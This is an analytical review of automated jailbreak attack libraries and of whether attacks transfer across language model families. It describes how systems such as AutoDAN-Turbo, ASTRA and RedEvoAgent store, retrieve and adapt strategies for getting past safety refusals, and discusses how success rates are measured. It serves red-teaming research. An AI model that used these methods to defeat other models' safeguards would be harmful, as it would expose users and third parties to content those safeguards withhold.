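# Reusable attack libraries and shared weaknesses across language model families

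## Attack libraries and the basics of case-based reasoning

An attack library is a stored collection of strategies for making a language model produce what its developer trained it to withhold. An automated testing system searches the library for a strategy that worked before, adapts it to a new request and tries it, sometimes on a model built after the strategy was stored. Such libraries have become common since 2024, but the idea behind them dates to the early 1980s, when AI researchers began to build programs that solve a new problem by recalling a solved one. They called the method case-based reasoning, and much of what they learned about storing and reusing solutions is also relevant to attack libraries.

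### Refusal and jailbreaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. A complete pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, through further training on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Safety training is part of post-training and teaches refusal, which means turning down a harmful request or giving only a harmless answer to it. Models from one developer that share an architecture and a training lineage form a model family, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma.

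Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but rewording a request can sometimes get past the refusal. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out content it would normally refuse to give. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points among the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Those three may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for.

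Developers attack their own models, a practice known as red teaming, to find such failures before others do and because successful attacks make good training material. OpenAI does both with GPT-Red, an attacker model described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. GPT-Red found working attacks on every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6. OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, and in a later exercise fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on that model succeeded. The exercise used prompt injection, an attack closely related to jailbreaking. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

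### Counting a success

A judge, which may be a person but is usually another language model, decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of success. Some researchers count any response that is not an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt at an answer, and the strictest require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose.

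The threshold for counting a response as a success can determine the reported success rate. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as success. One of their strategies had a success rate of 3.0% on GLM 5.2, but 57 of the 67 responses had received a 3 or a 4. With a threshold of 3, the rate would have been 88%.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Despite its name it counts requests, not attacks, and so it depends on the query budget, the number of attempts a tester may spend on each request. Suppose a tester makes up to ten attempts at each of five requests and stops at the first success:

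| Harmful request | First successful attempt | Budget of 1 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | success | success |
| B | 3rd | failure | success |
| C | 7th | failure | success |
| D | 10th | failure | success |
| E | none | failure | failure |
| **Attack success rate** | | **20%** | **80%** |

The attempts are identical in both columns. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The overall success rate also depends on how *p* varies across requests. If *p* is 0.1 for every request, the success rate rises from 10% with one attempt to about 65% with ten. If attempts always succeed on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest, the rate stays at 10% however many attempts the tester makes.

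Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily published comparisons of jailbreak methods can go wrong. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their own method on a Llama 2 chat model, against 31% for a rival. But their method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, whereas the rival generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a smaller Llama 2 chat model 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating the plain requests evidently achieved most of what the best jailbreak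 method did.

Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates can differ from model to model. Suppose two models each actually comply with half of all requests. On the first, the judge recognises 76% of the true successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes; on the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second model looks weaker only because of the judging. Maple and colleagues found that their own model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a panel of several independent judges to keep such errors out of its headline figures.

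### From lists of prompts to libraries

The first jailbreaks were written by hand. People asked the model to play a role, or disguised the request in an unusual encoding or a rarely used language, and shared the prompts that worked. A list of such prompts is easy to replay but soon stops working, because a developer can train a model on it. Maple and colleagues keep their attack set secret partly for this reason. According to the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, single fixed prompts increasingly fail, but attackers who adjust to the model's refusals remain a credible threat.

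Automated search came next, from about 2023. Some methods used access to a model's internal calculations to find strings of characters that stopped it from refusing. Others had one language model attack another and rewrite its attempt after every failure. This saved labour. *AutoRISE* (2026) points out that red teaming by hand is expensive and cannot keep up with the pace of new releases. But each search mostly produced an attack that worked for one request, and the next search started from nothing.

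Attack libraries store the strategies that a search has found. RedAgent (2024) stores abstract descriptions of strategies to guide later attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo discovers strategies during its own attempts and reuses them, and ASTRA (2025) separates effective strategies from those that are only promising. Wen and colleagues' system stores each entry as a short written procedure that records when and how to apply a strategy, with program code where needed. AutoRISE goes further by having an agent rewrite the code of the attack strategy itself.

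All of these differ from a list in that the system can search the collection, adapt an entry to the request at hand, and add new entries. Wen and colleagues began with 16 entries and ran them against a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, with up to ten attempts at each. Their system then analyzed its failures, wrote new entries, and tried up to 20 of those on each instruction for which the earlier attempts had failed. The average success rate across five target models rose from 56.7% to 74.2%.

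Part of that rise comes from the larger budget. Wen and colleagues also tested a tree-search method that keeps no library, and its success rate on the same five models rose from 62.8% to 75.1% when its budget grew from 10 attempts to 30. Extra attempts alone therefore added 12.3 points, compared with a gain of 17.5 points for the system with the growing library. The new entries probably contributed something, most visibly on GPT-5.4, where the library system rose from 13.9% to 62.5% and the tree search from 19.6% to 28.5%. On the other models, the library system's advantage is small or absent.

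### Case-based reasoning

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, explain the older method with the example of a physician whose patient reminds her of someone she treated two weeks earlier. If the two patients share important symptoms, rather than superficial traits such as hair colour, the earlier diagnosis and treatment are a sensible place to start. A program can work the same way if it has a memory of solved problems, called a case base, and repeats four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution after testing it, and retain whatever is likely to help in future.

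According to Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, case-based reasoning is worthwhile under two assumptions: similar problems have similar solutions, and the kinds of problem that come up tend to recur. When both hold, recalling an earlier solution takes less work than solving each problem from scratch. Stored cases also help where nobody can write down good general rules, since a case records what actually happened. Failures are worth storing too, because they can help avoid repeating a mistake.

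The weak point of case-based reasoning is how it judges similarity. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, report that several researchers came to doubt whether the most similar case is also the most useful one, or the easiest to adapt. A program that compares only surface features may match cases on irrelevant details such as hair colour. Large case bases also face the utility problem, where searching the stored knowledge can take more time than using it saves.

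### The four steps in an attack library

In an attack library a case consists of a situation, a strategy and an outcome. The situation is a harmful request together with the target model, the one under test. The strategy is the library entry, and the outcome is the judge's verdict. The four steps then carry over fairly directly:

| Step | The physician | The attack library |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | recalls a patient with the same important symptoms | the system looks up entries that worked in similar situations |
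| Reuse | proposes the earlier treatment | an attacker model turns the entry into a concrete attempt |
| Revise | watches the effect and corrects the treatment if it fails | the target responds, the judge scores the response, and the system alters a strategy that failed |
| Retain | remembers the result for later patients | the system stores the strategy with its score |

The physician can see whether her patient recovers, but a library relies on a judge to determine whether an attack worked, and the judge's errors accumulate at the last step. Wen and colleagues keep a new strategy if it succeeds on at least one request on which earlier attempts had failed. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failures, a worthless strategy tried on 100 such requests has an 87% chance of entering the library, by the same formula as before.

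Leake's second assumption is less reliable for attack libraries than for medicine, because a developer may have trained the next model on the recorded attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

His first assumption, "It worked there, so it should work here", can refer to a new request, a new attacker model or a new target model. *ASTRA* tested the first two with a frozen library, one that no longer changes, and the library remained effective on a second set of requests and with other attacker models. This is useful to a tester, but it does not show whether different targets fail for the same reason. Testing that requires using the same attack on different targets.

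Wen and colleagues ran such a test with seven of their new entries, sending identical prompts to the model on which each entry had evolved and to two models that had played no part in its development. The average success rate was 36.2% on the original targets, 25.6% on GLM 5.2 and 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The higher rate on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is weak evidence of a shared flaw because that model is easy to attack in general. Attacks using only the 16 starting entries had already succeeded on 97.9% of the standard requests within ten attempts. Transfer also often fails. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found on one of nine models and replayed them on the other eight, many were specific to their original target.

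When the same attack from the library succeeds on two separately trained models, the models may share a weakness with a common cause in their data, training or internal workings. Alternatively, the attack may be strong enough, and tried enough times, to succeed on each model for a different reason.

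## How a library stores, retrieves and adapts attacks

Before testers can determine whether an attack works on two models for the same reason, they need to know that both models received the same attack, which depends on what the library stores. Some libraries store the exact prompt sent to the target. Others store a paragraph of advice that an attacker model uses to write a new prompt each time, so two targets may fail on prompts that share little beyond the name of a strategy.

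### Four kinds of entry

A fixed prompt is a complete text, including the harmful request, that a tester can resend word for word. A template keeps the wording around the request and leaves a gap for the request. A described strategy explains an approach in ordinary language, usually with some guidance and an example, and the attacker model has to turn it into a prompt. An executable skill is a procedure or program that carries out the attack, and it may call other tools or change its approach after a refusal.

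| Entry | What stays the same on a new target | What can change | What success on both targets shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | every word | nothing | both fail on this text |
| Template | the wording around the request | the request | both fail on this wording, for the requests tried |
| Described strategy | the idea | the whole prompt | the attacker model can turn the idea into something that works on each |
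| Executable skill | the procedure | the prompt, the number of steps, sometimes the technique | the procedure finds a working attack on each |

Two models can fail on the same prompt for different reasons, so a shared failure doesn't establish a shared cause. Using a fixed prompt does rule out that the attacker model found a separate attack for each target. If the library entry describes a strategy instead, that remains possible even in frozen transfer, where nobody changes the entry between targets, because the attacker model writes different prompts from the same description. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by sending identical prompts to every target.

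Executable skills vary a good deal. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores each attack as Python code. The system starts with four human-designed attacks and adds eight more, which it programs itself after searching recent research papers. If a new attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of trial requests, the system revises the code. Some of the stored programs re-encode a request in a set way, so they behave much like templates. Another has a language model rewrite the prompt in response to refusals, and its success on two targets shows only that the rewriting eventually worked on both.

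A tester who only wants to find failures has reason to prefer flexible entries, because rigid ones can make attacks less successful. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them edit files and call outside services. When MiniMax-M2.5 ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code, plain harmful requests succeeded in 72.5% of cases. Wrapping the same requests in stored templates cut the rate to 40.4% and raised explicit refusals from 26.1% to 47.1%. The templates probably made the requests look more suspicious.

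### Indexing by response or by request

AutoDAN-Turbo and ASTRA both store descriptions of strategies, but they file them differently. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy as any added text that raises the judge's score. To build its library, the system compares two attempts at the same request and, if one scored higher, has a language model describe what made the difference. Each entry contains a name, a definition, the better prompt as an example and the gain in score. The system files the entry under the target's response to the weaker attempt.

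For filing and searching, both systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. ASTRA compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

When a target refuses an attempt, AutoDAN-Turbo finds the 2*k* library entries filed under the responses most similar to that refusal and keeps the *k* with the largest past gains. If *k* is 2 and the four closest entries have gains of 1.5, 6, 3 and 2.5, the system keeps the entries with gains of 6 and 3. It would not consider an entry with a gain of 8 that ranked fifth in similarity. If the best gain exceeds 5, the attacker model receives only that entry. If the best gain is between 2 and 5, the attacker model may combine all entries in that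 range. If it is below 2, the system tells the attacker model to avoid these strategies and try something else. On the first attempt, the attacker model works without the library because there is no response to search with.

ASTRA, described in *An Automated Framework for Strategy Discovery, Retrieval, and Evolution* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), files each entry under the harmful request it was created for. A judge scores every response from 1 to 10. A 10 puts the entry in the effective tier, a score above 5 but below 10 in the promising tier, and anything lower in the ineffective tier. For a new request, ASTRA retrieves up to three entries from each tier whose similarity to the request exceeds 0.5. It instructs the attacker model to build on the effective entries, improve the promising ones and avoid the ineffective ones. If no entry is similar enough, the attacker model invents its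 own approach.

ASTRA searches its library using the request, so it can help from the first attempt. AutoDAN-Turbo searches using the target's response, so it has to fail once before it can search, but different kinds of refusal then lead to different entries. ASTRA's search is the same on every attempt, and its results change only as the library grows. Because ASTRA files each failed attempt under the request it is working on, that failure is a perfect match for the next search. After three failures, these recent entries can fill all the places for ineffective entries.

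Neither index includes which model was targeted. If a library contains attacks on several models, a search by request or response cannot by itself separate a strategy that works on Llama from one that works only on Gemini. RedEvoAgent instead measures each of its attack tools separately for every combination of target model and agent software.

### Similar problems, similar solutions

Both designs depend on Leake's assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. In ASTRA, the problem is what the request asks for, while in AutoDAN-Turbo it is how the target responded to an attempt that fell short. Matching by request can fail because two requests on the same topic may need quite different strategies, and one strategy may work on many unrelated topics. Matching by response can fail because refusals are often short and formulaic. If a target refuses everything in nearly the same words,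 the similarity between its refusals reveals little about which strategy would work next.

The most similar case may not be the easiest to adapt, so researchers in case-based reasoning developed adaptation-guided retrieval, which selects the case whose solution needs the least work to fit the new problem. For example, an attack library might contain one entry from an almost identical request, whose strategy relied on a peculiarity of that request, and another from a distant topic, whose strategy would suit nearly any request. A search by similarity would return the close entry first, even if an attacker model could adapt it only 20% of the time and the distant one 50% of the time.

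AutoDAN-Turbo's ranking by past gain partly answers this objection, since it places entries that made a large difference before higher. But the gain depends on the starting score. A strategy that raised a score from 1 to 9 has a gain of 8, while one that raised it from 6 to 9 has a gain of 3, though both reached the same result. In the first stage of building the library, AutoDAN-Turbo picks pairs of attempts at random, so an entry can rank highly partly because the other attempt in its pair scored poorly.

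ASTRA's tiers have a comparable weakness, because a single score on a single request determines where an entry goes. Two of the example entries that Liu, Zhu and colleagues publish, one classed as promising and the other as ineffective, rely on much the same pretext. The difference may lie in the request or the execution rather than in the idea. AutoRedTeamer instead keeps running totals of each attack's uses, successes and queries, and records which sequences of attacks have worked. Such totals need more data, but a single lucky verdict distorts them less.

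Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran ASTRA with four embedding models for retrieval, and its success rate varied little, from 91.0% to 93.8% on GPT-4o and from 86.0% to 90.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The search may be robust to the choice of embedding model, or the attacker model may do nearly as well with any reasonable entry. Replacing the retrieved entries with random ones from the same tiers would help to decide between these explanations.

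Zhang and colleagues are more critical of retrieval by similarity. They compared RedEvoAgent with RedCodeAgent, a system that looks up complete records of similar successful attacks. On AgentHarm, a test that grades how far an agent carries out a harmful task, RedCodeAgent scored 37.5 out of 100 against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code. Plain requests scored 47.7, and the best single attack tool scored 67.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the retrieved records did not help in this setting. But retrieval may not have been the main problem. Their own attacker scored 34.3 on the same test with no stored experience, so much of the problem may have been that attacker models chose poorly among the available tools.

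RedEvoAgent condenses all its experience into one written document, which the attacker model receives for every request, so no retrieval is needed. The system first tests seven attack tools separately and then records complete attacks in which the attacker model chooses among them. It credits each success to the last tool used before the target complied. Without that rule, a tool that the attacker model chose often would appear in many successful records and seem better than it was. A language model proposes edits to the document, and the system accepts a new version only if it does better on separate validation cases.

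That check can fail when the validation set is small. In one experiment on AgentHarm with 20 validation cases, the fourth round of edits raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, so the system accepted the edits. But on the 148 test cases, the score dropped from 28.8 to 20.8. The new version focused on using two tools repeatedly, while the earlier one had told the attacker model to try a wider range.

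### What the library adds to the attacker

An attack's success rate depends not only on the library but also on the attacker model, the number of attempts and how easy the target is to attack. The best way to measure the library's effect is to remove only the library. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did this with ASTRA on five targets, making ten attempts at each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The table also includes their results for PAIR, a method in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each failure without keeping a library.

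| Target | PAIR | ASTRA without its library | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.8% | 38.5% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.5% | 65.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 60.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| **Average** | **22.7%** | **48.5%** | **71.9%** |

The library adds about 23 points on average and helps on every target. ASTRA leads PAIR by 49 points, so attributing the whole lead to the library would overstate its effect by about a factor of two. Some of the rest probably comes from the attacker model, which was GLM-4.5 for ASTRA and GPT-4o for PAIR.

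All three tiers contribute. The average falls to 58.6% without the effective entries, 65.3% without the promising ones and 65.4% without the ineffective ones. Records of failure are evidently useful, as Leake argued for case-based reasoning in general. However, some of this benefit may come from within a single request, because ASTRA stores each failure immediately and can retrieve it for the next attempt. The experiment does not separate this from the benefit of reusing strategies found on earlier requests.

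How well the library works also depends on the model that uses it. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave the library built by GLM-4.5 to four other attacker models, the average success rate was 66.7% for Qwen3-32B, 66.3% for GPT-4o, 65.0% for Qwen3-8B and 55.2% for a Gemini 2 Flash model. They did not report the four models' success rates without a library, so it is unclear how much the library helped them. Against Llama-3-8B, the Gemini attacker reached 32.5% with the library, less than GLM-4.5 reached without one.

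A poor judge can do more harm than a weak attacker. On GPT-4o, replacing GLM-4.5 with the much smaller Qwen3-8B for writing attacks and extracting strategies reduced ASTRA's success rate from 93.8% to 81.5%. Using Qwen3-8B as the judge instead reduced it to 76.3%, with GPT-4o still grading the final results in every case. ASTRA uses the judge's verdicts to determine when to stop and where to file each entry. If the judge wrongly reports a success, ASTRA stops working on that request too early and files a useless strategy in the effective tier.

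The original results for AutoDAN-Turbo are harder to break down. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, it averaged a 57.7% success rate on HarmBench across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, the best of five rival methods, which uses eight predefined strategies. Its success rate ranged from 34.3% on Llama-2-7B to 88.5% on a GPT-4 Turbo model. Before this test, AutoDAN-Turbo had gone through the same 400 requests five times to build its library, with up to 150 attempts per request each time. Liu, Li and colleagues gave the rival methods the same total number of attempts. When they applied the library to requests that had not been used to build it, the success rate dropped by less than 4%, so memorising particular requests cannot explain much of the lead.

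AutoDAN-Turbo's results while it was still building its library provide indirect evidence of what the library contributes. With ten attempts per request, the system averaged 12.2% on seven targets, compared with 9.0% for TAP, a tree-search method without a library. TAP stopped improving at 22.6%, after 25 attempts per request, while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 52.5% at 125 attempts. If the library caused this advantage, one would expect it to grow as entries accumulate, as it did, but the two systems also search differently.

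With the library complete, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 queries for each successful attack, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. According to Zhou and colleagues, building the library took 60,000 queries. A tester would need roughly 1,300 successful attacks to save that many queries relative to PAIR. Zhou and colleagues' own system, AutoRedTeamer, used only 82 queries to prepare its attacks.

AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of 240 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-70B and on 28% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2% for AutoDAN-Turbo on Claude. To examine what the library contributes, Zhou and colleagues varied its contents and tested each version on Llama-3.1-70B. The success rate was 75% with only human-designed attacks, 78% with only attacks the system had added, and 82% with both. These differences are small for 240 requests, and the text accompanying the results gives 86% rather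 than 82% for the full library. All three versions kept the record of past attempts, so the experiment does not show how much remembering their results helps.

RedEvoAgent offers a fuller comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 280 cases from Agent Security Bench, where an attack counts as a success if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The attacker model was GPT-4o mini, and the target was MiniMax-M2.5 running in two different agent programs, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex:

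| Method | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 72.5% | 63.2% |
| Best single attack tool | 91.8% | 81.1% |
| Attacker model with no skill document | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Attacker model with general advice written by people | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Attacker model with a skill evolved for this software | 93.2% | 92.8% |

In Claude Code, the evolved skill scored almost 16 points higher than the attacker model alone, but only 1.4 points higher than the best single tool. Most of the gain there came from steering the attacker model towards a tool that already worked. When Zhang and colleagues left the measurements of individual tools out of the evolution process, the resulting skill reached just 76.9%, no better than using no skill. In Codex, where no single tool was as strong, the skill beat the best one by almost 12 points, and combining tools seems to have mattered more.

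A more capable attacker gains less from a skill. In Claude Code, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 89.7% of cases without a skill and 95.3% with the skill evolved using GPT-4o mini. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 83.3% to 90.6%. Without any stored experience, changing the attacker from GPT-4o mini to Qwen3-8B raised the success rate by 12 points.

### Four kinds of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for several different experiments. They may test a library with new requests, attacker models, agent software or targets, but only tests on new targets can help show whether targets share weaknesses.

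ASTRA's frozen library remained almost as effective against most targets on 50 new requests from another set. Liu, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the strategies had captured "underlying vulnerabilities" in the models' defences. The result indicates that a strategy can work against a given target on requests other than the one that produced it, but the targets did not change.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also report what they call cross-model transferability, which here refers to attacker models, not targets. They replaced GLM-4.5 as the attacker with the two Qwen models, GPT-4o and Gemini. If several attacker models can use the same entry, it is clear enough for them to follow and does not depend on some quirk of the model that wrote it. This is useful to a tester who wants to switch to a newer or cheaper attacker model, but it provides little information about the targets.

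Zhang and colleagues changed the agent software but kept the same target model, MiniMax-M2.5. In Codex, the attacker succeeded in 80.8% of cases without a skill, 90.5% with the skill evolved for Claude Code, and 92.8% with one evolved for Codex itself. The transferred skill achieved about four fifths of the gain from the Codex skill, and with 280 test cases, the remaining difference of 2.3 points could be due to chance. The test of reuse is well designed because it includes a baseline without a skill and a skill made for the new setting. However, the transferred skill consisted of advice about attacking a single model.

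Only Liu, Li and colleagues tested a frozen library on new targets. They built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B as both attacker and target, then tried every combination of seven attackers and seven targets. The table gives HarmBench success rates for two of the attackers. The last column gives earlier results for Llama-3-70B with the 56-strategy library it had built.

| Target | Llama-2-7B attacker, 21 strategies | Llama-3-70B attacker, same 21 strategies | Llama-3-70B attacker, its own library |
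|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (original target) | 27.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 31.8% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 33.4% | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.2% | 57.0% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 41.3% | 58.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 41.4% | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% |

Liu, Li and colleagues take this as strong transfer, which it is for a tester. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, the 21 inherited strategies averaged 49.7%, not far below the larger library's 53.3%. But with the original attacker, every new target was easier to attack than the one the library was built on. Among the new targets, success was lowest on the other Llama 2 models, the original target's closest relatives, and highest on Google's Gemini Pro. General differences in how well the targets resist attack explain this pattern better than a weakness particular to Llama-2-7B and inherited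 by its relatives. If the strategies mainly exploited such a weakness, the order should be closer to the reverse. Across all 49 combinations of attacker and target, the average success rate varied by 27 points across targets and 12 points across attackers.

The experiment also has no baseline without the library. Gemma-7B failed on 41.4% of requests when Llama-2-7B attacked it with the 21 strategies, but it might have failed on nearly as many without them. Because the library's entries were descriptions of strategies, the attacker model wrote new prompts for each target and adjusted them after every response.

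When Liu, Li and colleagues let the library keep growing, most attacker models added between 2 and 14 strategies and usually gained a few points. Llama-2-7B added none against any of the seven targets, even the five other than itself and Llama-2-13B, apparently because its library already contained all the strategies it could generate. A library's contents can therefore reflect the attacker model's abilities as much as the targets' weaknesses.

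It is less clear whether ASTRA's library was tested in a way that could show transfer between targets. The published algorithm takes one target as its input and starts with an empty library, which suggests a separate library for each target. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues also write that they ran the procedure on all the targets to construct "a mature strategy library", which suggests a single one. The main text does not resolve this. Either way, the frozen library was never tested on an unfamiliar target. A separate library would have been tested only on the model it was built from, and a shared one would already have contained strategies learned from every model in the test.

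Liu, Zhu and colleagues later ran ASTRA on three newer models and reached 92.0% on GPT-5.1, 90.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 96.3% on Qwen3-Max. These models would be new targets for a library built on the older ones, but the description of the experiment does not specify whether ASTRA reused that library or started with an empty one.

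## What would count as a shared weakness

The claim that two models share a weakness can mean three things, each stronger than the last. Prompt overlap means the same prompts succeed on both models. Strategy overlap means the same strategies succeed on both across many prompts and requests. A common cause means the attacks succeed on both for the same internal reason, and only this is a shared weakness in the full sense.

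An attacker model can write different prompts from one strategy, so the same strategy can work on two models even if no single prompt works on both. Neither kind of overlap shows that the models fail for the same reason. Suppose two models both answer harmful requests written in a rarely used language. One may do so because its safety training contained only English examples. The other may recognise the request as harmful but comply anyway because it was trained so heavily to help with foreign-language text. More safety examples in that language might fix only one of them.

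The inference from a reused attack to a shared weakness can be set out as an argument:

1. An entry found on model A works unchanged on model B.
2. A and B were trained independently.
3. Their failures overlap more than general attack strength, easy requests and judge error would produce.
4. Therefore, A and B share a weakness.

### Whether the entry works unchanged

If a tester reports only the best of many attempts, an entry can appear to transfer to model B even though B nearly always refuses it. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) send each prompt to a model ten times and have a judge score every response from 0 to 1. They call the average score the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a success of 0.9 but a strength of only 0.09.

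The way libraries select entries distorts the comparison in the other direction, making weaknesses look less shared than they are. Suppose model A fails 10% of the time on each of 100 prompts. If each prompt is tried once, about ten will succeed and enter the library, where they will seem to work every time. If model B also fails on these prompts 10% of the time, about one of the ten will work on B and the other nine will seem not to transfer. But A would also refuse about nine of the ten on a second try.

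The tester can fix both problems by sending fixed prompts to both models again, many times, and comparing the rates. The tester should also send the plain requests, because if B answers a request without the library entry, the entry wasn't needed.

### Whether the models are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training started from separately chosen random weights, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits the paper's purpose, which is to trace where openly released models come from. The argument from transfer requires a stricter condition, that A and B have nothing in common that could make them fail on the same attacks. Few pairs of current models come close to meeting this condition.

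Some models with different names do not even meet the narrow definition. Zhu and colleagues' test relies on the fact that the hidden units of a neural network have no natural order. If two networks started from separate random weights, the fifth unit of one should therefore resemble the fifth unit of the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The units usually still line up when one network was adapted from the other. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. A variant showed which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, so the developer's name is not a reliable guide either.

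Separately pretrained models still learn from much of the same text. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes it as a foundational building block of language models. The organization behind the archive cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it. The organization also estimates that the archive supplies 70–90% of the training text for nearly all large language models, though it has an interest in a high figure.

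Different filters change the size of the overlap but don't remove it. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares web collections built by separate teams. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while C4 and FineWeb-2 share only 0.66 billion. Outsiders can't make this comparison for most commercial models. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training data is among the subjects on which developers disclose least.

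Safety training can also overlap. OLMo 2 1B, an open model, uses the post-training recipe published by another project, Tülu 3. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe for their own models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The recipe's safety examples come from datasets that any developer can download, such as WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. Some of these examples are known jailbreaks that also appear in the benchmarks used to test models, so Chang and colleagues had to remove those jailbreaks from their test set.

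Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot. These are claims by competitors, but *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) also found signs of heavy distillation in most of the models it examined, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions.

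Distillation can make attacks transfer between model families. Angell and colleagues took one model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained three models from outside its family on them. Attacks that were strong on a trained model then succeeded more often on the model that had supplied the answers. Training on data that seems unrelated to safety can therefore make two models vulnerable to the same attacks.

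The evidence on architecture is less clear. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracies predict. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. The paper compares a Falcon3 transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with a Falcon model built on another architecture, Mamba. In the base versions, the Falcon transformer scored 0.062 with the Mamba model and 0.042 with Llama 3.1 8B, which is also a transformer. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But in the versions trained to follow instructions, the Falcon transformer scored 0.173 with Llama and 0.111 with the Mamba model. Goel and colleagues propose that similar instruction data may explain this,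 but architecture could also have contributed.

Few pairs of models, then, are independent in the sense that the argument requires. A weakness that two models inherit from common data still seems to count as shared, but it supports different predictions from one that arises separately in each. An inherited weakness should appear in other models trained on that data, and changing the data might remove it. Only a weakness that recurs in independent models would suggest that current training methods produce it whatever the data.

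Models trained on the same data don't necessarily share weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data failed on noticeably different prompts.

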